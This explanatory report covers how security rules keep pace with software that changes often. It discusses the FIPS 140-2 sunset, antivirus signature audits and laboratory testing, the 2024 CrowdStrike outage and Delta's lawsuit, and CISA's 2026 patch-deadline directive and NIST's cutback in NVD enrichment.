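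NIST's advice to patch first and recertify quickly is reasonable for a small fix to a known flaw. The case for it is weaker when an update rewrites the module or adds features, because more new code leaves more room for mistakes. FedRAMP partly makes this distinction by not counting new algorithms as updates, but a rewrite of an old algorithm would still count.

### Retiring the old standard

A certificate can also lose its standing because the standard changes, even if the product does not. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set out a seven-year move away from FIPS 140-2. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become "historical" on September 21, 2026, and Ivezic (2026) noted the change that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*.

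No software stopped working, and agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems, but they should not include them in new purchases. *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, by Allison of CIQ, argues that defence contractors who rely on historical certificates now have weaker evidence to show an auditor, though the change does not cancel those certificates retroactively. CIQ sells support for Linux and has an interest in customers moving away from historical modules. Updates of a module that has only a historical certificate no longer qualify under FedRAMP's current rule, which requires an active validation.

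NIST had warned that buyers might have few FIPS 140-3 modules to choose from for several years. By December 2026, Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records. OpenSSL users could move to version 3.1.2, whose certificate runs until March 2030. Buyers who wanted protection against quantum computers had far fewer choices, since only 23 of the 854 records covered either of the two main new algorithms. Eight software certificates covered the new signature algorithm, ML-DSA, and NIST issued six of them in November, after the old certificates had become historical.

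## Antivirus signatures and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

Antivirus makers change their products many times a day, too often for anyone to certify each change, so they divide each product into an engine and detection content. The engine is the program that opens files, monitors other software and blocks what looks dangerous. A new version may come out every month or so. The detection content, or signatures, is data the engine uses to recognise threats. One entry might hold the hash of a known malicious file, and another might describe suspicious behaviour, such as a program encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute.

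The split lets a vendor respond to a new virus within hours, without rebuilding and retesting the engine. It also rests on the assumption that new content can't do much harm because it is only data. That assumption proved wrong in April 2010, when McAfee released signatures that misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled many computers running Windows XP. New content did harm on a far larger scale in July 2024.

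### What a payment card auditor checks

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card payments to keep anti-malware software "current via automatic updates", but it doesn't name a product or a signature version. The auditor checks the software's settings to confirm that automatic updates are on, then examines computers and logs to confirm that the latest signatures arrived promptly.

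The auditor does not review the signatures themselves, because there are too many, vendors keep most of them secret, and a review would be out of date before the auditor finished it. The standard also requires the product to detect all known types of malware, which the auditor checks by looking at the vendor's documentation and the product's configuration. Evidence that the product detects them well has to come from other sources, mainly testing laboratories.

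Auditing the update process produces a verdict that someone else can check later. If the logs show that a shop's tills received the March 3 signatures that evening, a second auditor can confirm it without a copy of those signatures. The standard requires companies to keep the logs for at least 12 months. That is enough for an annual audit, but a lawsuit can easily last longer.

The rulebook changes slowly and has version numbers and effective dates. Version 4.0.1 says that companies must justify in a written risk analysis how often they scan for malware, a requirement that was optional until March 31, 2025. A court could therefore establish what the rule was on any given day, even though the signatures had changed thousands of times.

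This kind of audit has some gaps. "Promptly" is not defined in hours. Updates can also stop without anyone noticing. SecurityMetrics' *Auditor Tips* advises companies to check that signatures still arrive after each engine upgrade, because the new version may need different firewall rules or folder permissions. A log of successful updates also doesn't show whether the updates were any good. The Council's guidance recommends installing updates as soon as possible, but it also allows a company to download them to a central location and test them first.

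The EICAR antivirus test has hardly changed in decades. It uses a file containing a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus vendors have agreed to treat as a virus. Anyone can put the file on a computer and see whether the antivirus reacts. The test is easy to repeat because the file is always the same, but it only proves that the scanner is switched on.

### How laboratories test products that change hourly

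A laboratory that wants to compare ten antivirus products has to deal with ten moving targets. If it tests one product at noon and another at six, the second vendor has had six more hours to learn about the same malware. Laboratories have three main ways to keep the comparison fair:

- **Recorded versions.** The tester notes the version of the engine and the signatures, the time of the last update, the settings, and a hash of each malware sample. A reader can then tell exactly which product the result describes.
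- **Simultaneous tests.** The tester installs each product on an identical computer, lets them all update, and exposes them to the same malicious file or website at the same moment. The products still change from day to day, but each has had the same amount of time to prepare.
- **Retrospective tests.** The tester freezes every product's signatures on one date, disconnects the computers from the internet, and tries malware that first appeared after that date. No signature can match a sample that nobody had yet seen, so this measures how well the general rules in the product catch new threats.

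AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, ran retrospective tests for years. These are the easiest tests to reproduce, because another tester with the frozen installations and the samples can rerun them. But they measure a product that no customer uses, since customers receive updates and are normally online.

Being online matters because most modern products also query the vendor's servers about unfamiliar files. The product sends a file's hash or other details, and the server returns a verdict based on what the vendor knows at that moment. The laboratory cannot save a copy of the server, so it cannot repeat the test exactly. The test can also change later results, because the first query may alert the vendor to a new sample that its servers recognise the next time.

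What a laboratory can do is record each reply and repeat the method with fresh samples. Suppose a product blocks 396 of 400 samples, or 99%. If the samples are independent, the standard error is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 400) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

so another 400 samples of the same difficulty would usually give a result between 98% and 100%. A second laboratory that gets 98.5% has broadly confirmed the first result, although it used different malware and the product had changed. If it gets 90%, the percentages alone cannot show whether a worse product, harder malware or a laboratory's mistake explains the drop.

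### The update of July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, Falcon, protects the computers of large organisations. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company sent new detection methods to the sensor. CrowdStrike included "Sensor Content" in new versions of the sensor, which it tested extensively and released gradually. Customers could install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent "Rapid Response Content" from its servers whenever its engineers wanted to look for a new kind of attack, and the customer's choice of version did not apply to this content.

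A cautious customer could therefore pin the sensor and still receive new content on the day CrowdStrike published it. Engineers wrote this content by filling in templates, each with a fixed number of fields. Each completed template described a pattern that the sensor compared with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these completed templates crashed Windows.

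1. **The template.** In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined the template gave it 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. **The tests.** CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21, which meant that anything would match. So did the four forms it released between March 5 and April 24. The sensor never had to look at a 21st value, so nobody discovered that it was missing.
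3. **The validator.** On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more forms, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. Its Content Validator checked them against the definition file. Since that file allowed 21 fields, both forms passed.
4. **The interpreter.** The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor's Content Interpreter tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20. It picked up whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of some text. The code did check that the address was not empty, but the address was invalid, which is a different problem.
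5. **The crash.** CrowdStrike's driver ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake of this kind stops the whole computer. Windows shut down with a blue error screen.

A simple bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, would have prevented the crash.

CrowdStrike also put each new Windows version of the sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, which tested it with the content that was current at the time. Version 7.11 already had the missing-value fault when it was certified, but the content used in the tests did not trigger it. Rapid Response Content is configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stressed after the outage, but it determined which part of the code ran. Anyone who certifies an engine whose content can change therefore needs to test it with bad content as well as current content.

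### Ten days of repairs

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during that time or had a sensor older than version 7.11. Customers who kept their sensors two versions behind the latest were protected only if that version was older than 7.11.

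Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Windows loads CrowdStrike's driver early in startup, so many of these computers read the faulty file and crashed again each time they restarted. Technicians often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key.

By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. CrowdStrike normally sees a variation of about 1% from week to week, so by this measure the recovery was essentially complete. The figure covers all customers together and does not show how long any one customer's systems were down.

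The same faulty file did much more damage to some airlines than to others. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million customers. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of their help.

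### Changes at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

CrowdStrike's analysis listed several failures. Correcting any one of them earlier could have prevented or reduced the outage. The analysis also gave dates for most of the repairs.

| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed | When (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The template and the sensor code disagreed about the number of fields | A check for mismatches whenever engineers build the sensor | In use from July 27 |
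| The interpreter did not check the length of the list | A bounds check | Added July 25, due to reach customers by August 9 |
| The validator relied on the wrong number | A check against the number of values the sensor really supplies | Due by August 19 |
| CrowdStrike tested each template, but not every completed form | Tests of every new form before release | In place by August 6 |
| Everyone received new content at once | Staged rollout | In place by August 6 |
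| Customers could not hold content back | Settings for when and where new content arrives | In place by August 6 |

In a staged rollout, a vendor releases an update to a small group first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike's new process begins with a trial group and then moves through larger groups, known as rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and looks for crashes, slow computers and a sudden rise in false alarms, and can withdraw the update if it finds any. It also publishes release notes on content updates, which give customers a record of what changed.

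Microsoft responded to the Windows crashes by setting conditions for antivirus makers across the industry. Under the 2025 version of its Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for vendors that want to work closely with Windows, members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. These requirements, like those in PCI DSS, govern the process, so Microsoft can check that a vendor uses rings without approving individual updates.

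Microsoft also began work on a way for security products to run outside the kernel, and announced a private preview for vendors in June 2025. If a product outside the kernel has the same fault, the product fails but Windows can keep running. However, running in the kernel helps security software monitor other programs and lets it start before most malware can. In August 2024, CrowdStrike said that significant work remained before a robust product could work without a kernel driver.

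### Delta's lawsuit

In October 2024, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, accusing it of forcing "untested and faulty updates" on its customers (Delta Air Lines, 2024). Delta claimed more than $500 million in losses. It said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and had never agreed to this one. CrowdStrike answered that the companies' subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

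Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on May 16, 2025 that Delta could pursue a claim for computer trespass, or unauthorised access to a computer. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge as referring to an update sent "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates". If Delta proves this, the access could be unauthorised even though Delta had agreed to have the software on its computers. Vendors then could not safely assume that a general permission to update overrides a customer's specific refusal. The claim may depend heavily on what Delta refused, because CrowdStrike's version settings applied to the sensor but not to content updates.

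The judge also allowed a claim for gross negligence, a more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes her reasoning. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted that the company did something "horribly wrong". The ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because the judge had to assume at this stage that Delta's allegations were true. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* notes that she applied the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss.

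News reports differ on how the judge ruled on Delta's fraud claim. Transportation Today reported that she dismissed it, whereas The Star reported that she let Delta pursue a narrower version, about a promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into its computers. The Star's account fits the quoted parts of the ruling better, because the judge rejected only claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract on June 30, 2022.

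Delta may win and still recover only a small part of its losses. The contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions of dollars. The judge was not persuaded by Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence and similar claims for losses that a contract already covers. She pointed out that two sophisticated businesses could have agreed to exclude the rule.

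The parties in the case were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter that ended on April 30, 2026. Other lawsuits had already failed or failed soon afterwards. In June 2025, a federal court in Texas dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers because the federal Airline Deregulation Act barred their claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld that decision on May 20, 2026 without giving reasons. Neither court had to decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless. Investors who accused the company of misleading them also lost, and they did not appeal.

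Even so, the outage has been expensive for CrowdStrike. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's accounts, puts expenses from the incident and related matters at about $178 million, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026. The next quarter added $18 million. Product liability law sets the general rules on who is liable for an update, but the contract may matter more in this case.

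### Slower updates and longer exposure

Holding an update back protects computers from its mistakes but leaves them exposed to the malware it would have stopped. A rough calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an update crashes computers, C the cost of a crash per computer, and h the delay in hours. Let r be the chance per hour that a waiting computer catches malware the update would have blocked, and M the cost of an infection. If a small first group reveals any crash before the others receive the update, waiting is worthwhile for the others when

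p × C > h × r × M.

Suppose one update in 10,000 causes crashes, a crash costs $500 per computer, an infection costs $5,000, and the delay is four hours. The expected cost of crashes from releasing the update immediately is then five cents per computer. Waiting is better if fewer than 2.5 computers per million would be infected each hour. Most new malware probably spreads more slowly than that among any one vendor's customers, but a fast worm could exceed that rate. These figures are invented, and the real ones vary widely (a crashed hospital server costs far more than $500). The calculation still suggests that vendors should have a faster route for emergencies, with stages lasting minutes instead of hours.

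CrowdStrike said the July 19 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done customers little harm. The crashes also appeared quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the same computers and noticed the problem before going further, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Testing the update for a few minutes on one ordinary Windows computer with a current sensor would probably have revealed the fault before any customer received it.

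Staged rollout works less well for faults that take time to show. A signature that misses a virus does not make a computer crash, and the vendor may learn about it only after an attack. The first group of computers to get an update also has to resemble the rest. If none of them has a particular rare but important program, the vendor won't learn that the update breaks that program until a later stage.

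Staging also complicates the records, because different customers may have different content at the same time, and one customer's laptops may be ahead of its servers. An auditor or court that wants to know what protected a particular computer needs that computer's own log, since the vendor's release date no longer shows what the computer was running. Customers who delay updates themselves also have a problem under PCI DSS. A shop that tests new signatures for a day before installing them is following the Council's guidance, but it may still have to persuade its auditor that a one-day delay counts as prompt.

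## The CVE list and deadlines for fixing software flaws

Antivirus products update themselves, but much of the other software in a large organisation changes only when somebody installs a fix. Software makers publish more fixes than anyone can install at once, so organisations have to choose which to install first. US federal agencies and many companies use three public lists to decide. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a number. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, describes the flaw and how serious it is. A catalog kept by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, records the flaws attackers are known to have used. Federal directives and private certification rules refer to these lists, so a new entry can immediately create a deadline for fixing a flaw.

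### From a number to a deadline

In June 2026 a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway between employees' phones and their employer's servers, passed through all three lists. Anyone who could reach the gateway over a network could take full control of it without logging in.

1. **The number.** The flaw became CVE-2026-10520. Numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities, which are mostly software makers and security organisations that the programme has authorised. A number can exist before the public learns anything about the flaw, and the programme marks it "reserved" until then.
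2. **The description.** The NVD showed a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. NVD records can also list the affected products in a form that scanning tools can read, so that a tool can match the flaw to software it finds on a computer.
3. **The listing.** On June 11, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.
4. **The deadline.** The catalog entry gave federal agencies until June 14, a Sunday.

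These details come from ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for companies that manage other firms' computers.

The severity score and the catalog use different criteria. The score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone has exploited the flaw. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog, notes that attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all CVEs. Many flaws rated "critical" had never been used in an attack, while some very damaging attacks had combined several lower-rated flaws. Of the flaws they did exploit, attackers used 42% on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days.

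CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker.

### A fixed duty and a moving list

BOD 22-01, a binding operational directive, required federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in CISA's catalog by the date listed there, normally within two weeks, or within six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. That requirement stayed the same for more than four years while the catalog kept changing. The catalog started with about 290 flaws in November 2021 and had passed 1,000 less than two years later, as CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* reported. CISA committed to adding a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using it.

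This is a dynamic reference, like the one the Kansas court struck down in the electrical code case, but two of that court's objections are weak here. A public agency writes both the directive and the list, and the list binds other government bodies rather than private parties, such as theatre owners, who might not know about it. Each entry also gives the date CISA added it and the date by which agencies must act. An agency with an unpatched Sentry gateway was within the deadline on June 12 and past it on June 15, regardless of what else CISA added that week.

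CISA gave no waivers. An agency that could not install a fix in time had to take the machine off its network or isolate it.

### The directive of June 2026

On June 10, 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the 2021 directive and an older one from 2019, which had set deadlines for internet-facing systems according to severity scores. In its announcement, CISA (2026) gave as one reason that artificial intelligence may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on those who have not installed it. The new directive sets each deadline by four questions:

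- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

CISA has committed to answering the last three questions for each flaw. Only the agency can answer the first, and it must do so for each machine, so the same flaw can have different deadlines on two machines in the same building.

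Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations. CERT/CC, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. If at least three answers point to danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Every flaw in the catalog has a deadline of 14 days or less. Flaws outside the catalog get 14 or 60 days if they have two of the other risk factors, and 60 days if their only risk factor is exposure or automation. The rest can wait for the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

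Under the old directive, CISA had occasionally set deadlines of one or three days without explaining them. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief who now works at the security company runZero, called this "a little mysterious" and counted 31 listings with three-day deadlines by the day the new directive came out. Now anyone who has the four answers can work out the deadline and check it against the one CISA set. CERT/CC also gives the table and each question a version number, so a later auditor can tell if the definition of "automatable" has changed.

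Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA began using the short deadlines in the catalog before then, as the Sentry entry shows. An auditor reviewing the summer of 2026 therefore has to establish both what the catalog listed and which directive governed an agency's deadline.

The directive affects private companies indirectly. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it, but it instructs agencies to review those contracts. Cloud providers have less flexibility. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP moved the deadline up to December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027 for providers under a corrective plan. After that, it will revoke the certification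 of any service that does not follow the rules. Providers who had planned around the old deadline lost almost six months of preparation time because another agency changed its rules.

### Two flaws worked through the table

Attackers can automate exploitation of the Sentry flaw, which gives them total control. Four days after listing it, CISA added a flaw in Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls an organisation's network connections. An attacker who has already logged in can create or overwrite files on the system. The login requirement makes the attack harder to automate, and CISA gave agencies 14 days to fix the flaw. The table below lists the Cisco flaw as not automatable and giving partial control, an assumption that fits that deadline.

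| Situation | Sentry flaw | Cisco flaw |
|---|---|---|
| In the catalog, machine exposed | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| In the catalog, machine not exposed | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Not in the catalog, machine exposed | 3 days | 60 days |
| Not in the catalog, machine not exposed | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Listing a flaw matters most for machines that outsiders cannot reach. If the new limits had already been in force, listing would have cut an agency's deadline for fixing a Sentry gateway on an internal network from 60 days on June 10 to three days on June 11, although neither the gateway nor the flaw had changed. For a gateway that outsiders could reach, the deadline would have stayed at three days, and listing would have added only the forensic check.

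Once CISA has listed these two flaws, their deadlines don't depend on whether the affected machine is exposed. Exposure still matters for other flaws. If a listed flaw gives an attacker total control but can't be exploited automatically, the deadline is three days on an exposed machine and 14 days elsewhere. That may explain why agencies had three days to fix a flaw in LiteSpeed's web-hosting plugin, which CISA listed the same day as Cisco's. An attacker needs an account on the server or some other foothold to use the LiteSpeed flaw, but can then take over the whole machine.

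An agency can change its own deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's blog post, notes that deadlines change with the circumstances, so taking a machine off the internet may give the agency more time. This rewards a sensible precaution, but an auditor then needs a dated record of when each machine was exposed. The meaning of "exposed" is also open to argument. Beardsley asks whether machines behind a firewall count as exposed once somebody discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let everything through, even if nobody has used the flaw yet.

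ENKVA reports that the limits are in calendar days and that the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. Taken literally, this could mean that a deadline has passed before it applies. Suppose that in January 2027, with the new limits in force, an agency finds a flaw like Cisco's on an exposed machine and has 60 days to act. If CISA lists the flaw four weeks later, the limit drops to 14 days from discovery, which have already passed. This problem didn't arise for the Cisco flaw itself because the catalog gave a due date of June 29, two weeks after the listing. A rule with a moving deadline should specify which date governs when the limit changes.

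### The forensic check

Installing a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so agencies must also check for intruders when a listed flaw is among the most dangerous. Inside Privacy summarises the timetable that CISA's guidance recommends, which is measured in hours from when the flaw is listed.

In the first two hours, the agency checks whether it has affected machines and calls in its response team. Within 24 hours, it saves evidence that would be lost when a machine shuts down, such as the contents of memory, and only then installs the fix. It starts isolating affected systems between six and 24 hours after the listing. Analysts spend the second day looking for stolen data and for ways back in that the attacker may have set up, and the agency completes a written report by the end of the third day.

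The order of the steps matters because a technician who installs the fix and restarts the machine first may erase the only trace of a break-in. The report also gives a later auditor a timeline of what the agency knew and did, which a list of installed updates does not provide.

### How well agencies met the old deadlines

The 2021 directive required agencies to report on their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found listed flaws at 35% of the organisations it observed in 2023 (*A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog*, 2024). It also found that federal civilian agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix them by the deadline, as The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*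 reported.

That is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the difference. Federal agencies also had to follow other security rules and received regular scans from CISA. A ratio also doesn't show how many deadlines the agencies missed.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the old two-week limit and 14 times the new three-day one. Most of those organisations had no legal duty to meet the deadlines, so the figures are weak evidence of how well federal agencies comply.

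Audits have also found problems at individual agencies. *DOI's Information Systems at Increased Risk Due to Unmitigated Vulnerabilities* (2025), by the Interior Department's inspector general, concluded that the department did not consistently address known flaws, despite its own policies and federal ones. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that by July 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs had left two high-risk flaws open for 17 to 21 months under a policy that allowed 60 days. Those two flaws may not have been in the catalog.

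CISA defends the three-day deadline by pointing out that it asks for less on most other flaws. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that agencies could meet the limit and that CISA had deliberately not chosen 24 hours. Beardsley said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about three days across more than a hundred agencies, and he expected such deadlines to be frequent. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). One agency is weak evidence for a government-wide rule, and the 1% could grow quickly if attackers automate more of their work. Nobody can measure compliance until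 the deadlines have been in force for a while.

### Attacks that come before the listing

A deadline that depends on evidence of attacks will often start after the attacks do. Dark Reading's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Take Months to Make KEV List* gives the example of a flaw in backup software that Veeam disclosed in March 2023. Attackers were probably using it by the end of that month, but CISA didn't add it to the catalog until August. CISA promises to act within 24 hours, but that period starts when CISA receives the evidence, not when the attacks begin. Caitlin Condon of the security company Rapid7 described the catalog as a high-quality source but a "trailing indicator".

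Requiring a clear remedy causes a second delay. In June 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft, which many organisations use for payroll and personnel records, before Oracle had a fix. Oracle released one on June 10, and CISA listed the flaw on June 12. It is hard to order agencies to install a fix before it exists, but that may be when they are in most danger. Wiley Rein notes that the new guidance does not address flaws that have no fix, or those that attackers are already exploiting before CISA lists them.

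The four questions partly address the first problem. If a flaw on an exposed machine can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control, it must be fixed within three days, even if CISA has never seen an attack. The 2021 directive set no deadline for such a flaw until it appeared in the catalog.

CISA also chose to focus on the edge of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* reports that CISA made this choice because attackers who are already inside tend to use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which patching does not fix. An agency could therefore meet every deadline in the directive and still be vulnerable to theft by attackers inside its network.

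### NIST stops describing every flaw

For years NIST tried to add a severity score and product data to every CVE in the NVD, which it calls enrichment. A large backlog built up from early 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to certain flaws, including those in the KEV catalog and those in what it defines as critical software. The others still appear in the database, labeled as not scheduled for immediate enrichment. NIST also moved the whole backlog of flaws published before March 1 out of the queue and stopped routinely calculating its own score where the numbering authority had already supplied one. Anyone who needs data on a particular flaw can request it by email, and NIST will provide it "as resources allow".

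NIST blamed a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. The programme published about 18,000 CVEs in 2020 and 48,000 in 2025, so NIST may have meant that the later figure was 263% of the earlier one. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025, and NIST does not expect the trend to let up soon. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop say AI is helping both researchers and attackers find flaws much faster.

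NIST's choice is easy to defend as a way to use limited staff, but the new policy took effect the day NIST announced it, which was hard on those who depended on the data. CISA, by contrast, gave agencies 180 days to prepare for new deadlines. Companies whose certification rules cited NVD scores got no notice, because NIST was formally changing only a database, not anyone's obligations.

### Pass and fail without a score

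The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires companies that handle card payments to have an approved scanning company test their internet-facing systems at least every three months. A flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more normally means a failed scan. Under the PCI Council's guide, scanning companies must take the score from the NVD. If the NVD does not list the flaw, they must score it themselves using the same system.

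That fallback keeps the scans going, but two competent people can score a flaw differently. Take one that lets a logged-in user read a little information they should not see. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the score for a flaw confined to one component is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. If the scorer thinks the attack is simple, the calculation is

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

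exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

score = 1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3.

The 0.77 stands for low attack complexity. A scorer who thinks the attack needs special conditions uses 0.44, which lowers exploitability to 1.62 and the score to 3.1. The shop fails the scan with 0.77 and passes with 0.44. As long as NIST scored everything, both scanning companies started from the same number, and a company that disagreed had to explain why in the report.

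FedRAMP's older scanning rules had more fallbacks. Assessors had to use the NVD's version 3 score, then its version 2 score if there was no version 3 score, and finally the scanning tool's own rating. The rating determined whether a cloud provider had 30, 90 or 180 days to fix the flaw. If the NVD had no score, the deadline could depend on which scanner the provider used.

NIST's decision to rely on scores from numbering authorities raises a different concern, because the authority is often the company that made the faulty software. The company has reasons to understate the severity of its own flaws, and its rating may now decide whether its customers pass an audit. But it also knows the product better than NIST does, so its scores may often be more accurate. Auditors should at least record who assigned each score.

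Missing product data can do more harm than a missing score. A scanner that relies on the NVD to match flaws to products may not report a flaw without that data. A system with the flaw can then pass, and its scan report looks the same as one for a system without it.

CISA's directive depends much less on the NVD, but it has a similar gap. According to the directive, CISA publishes its three answers "for every CVE ID". Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the published answers on the day the directive came out. He reported in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's assessments of automation and impact, so agencies would have to assess the rest themselves. VulnCheck sells the missing assessments, so it benefits from pointing this out. CISA's enrichment project began only in 2024, and some of the gap may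 consist of old flaws that few agencies still have.

FedRAMP's new rules handle missing answers in a way that other rulebooks could copy. A provider must assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless it has evidence to the contrary. A missing entry therefore leads to a shorter deadline, which gives the provider a reason to look for the evidence. However, providers will sometimes rush to fix flaws that were never urgent, and this will happen more often if submissions keep rising.

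### Dependence on a few list-keepers

All of these rules depend on somebody continuing to number flaws. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. The programme continued after that extension ended, and the flaws that CISA listed in June 2026 all had CVE numbers.

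If the numbering had stopped, CISA could not have listed any flaw that still lacked a CVE number, and without a listing some deadlines for fixing those flaws would never have shortened. The duty to fix listed flaws would have stayed in force unchanged, but the list would have fallen further behind.

The scare encouraged alternatives. Some members of the CVE board announced a foundation so that the programme would not depend on a single government contract, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database the following month. VulnCheck keeps a separate list of exploited flaws, which Garrity says often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA's does. Help Net Security mentions another measure, the EPSS score, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

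A second list protects against the loss of the first, but a rule that names two lists needs a way to resolve differences between them. If VulnCheck lists a flaw in March and CISA lists it in August, a company needs to know which date the deadline runs from. EPSS scores would be harder to use because they change from day to day, and a flaw could cross a threshold on Monday and drop back below it on Thursday. A rule could still use them by setting the deadline on the day the score first crosses the threshold and keeping that day's score on file. For legal deadlines, one official list with a named substitute is probably easier to administer than several lists of equal standing.

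### Recovering an old version of the lists

An auditor can look up what some lists contained on a past date. The CVE programme publishes its records through GitHub, a site that stores successive versions of files, and issues a complete copy every day. The NVD keeps a history of changes to each record. An auditor can use these to check, for example, whether a flaw had a score of 4.0 or more on the day of a scan.

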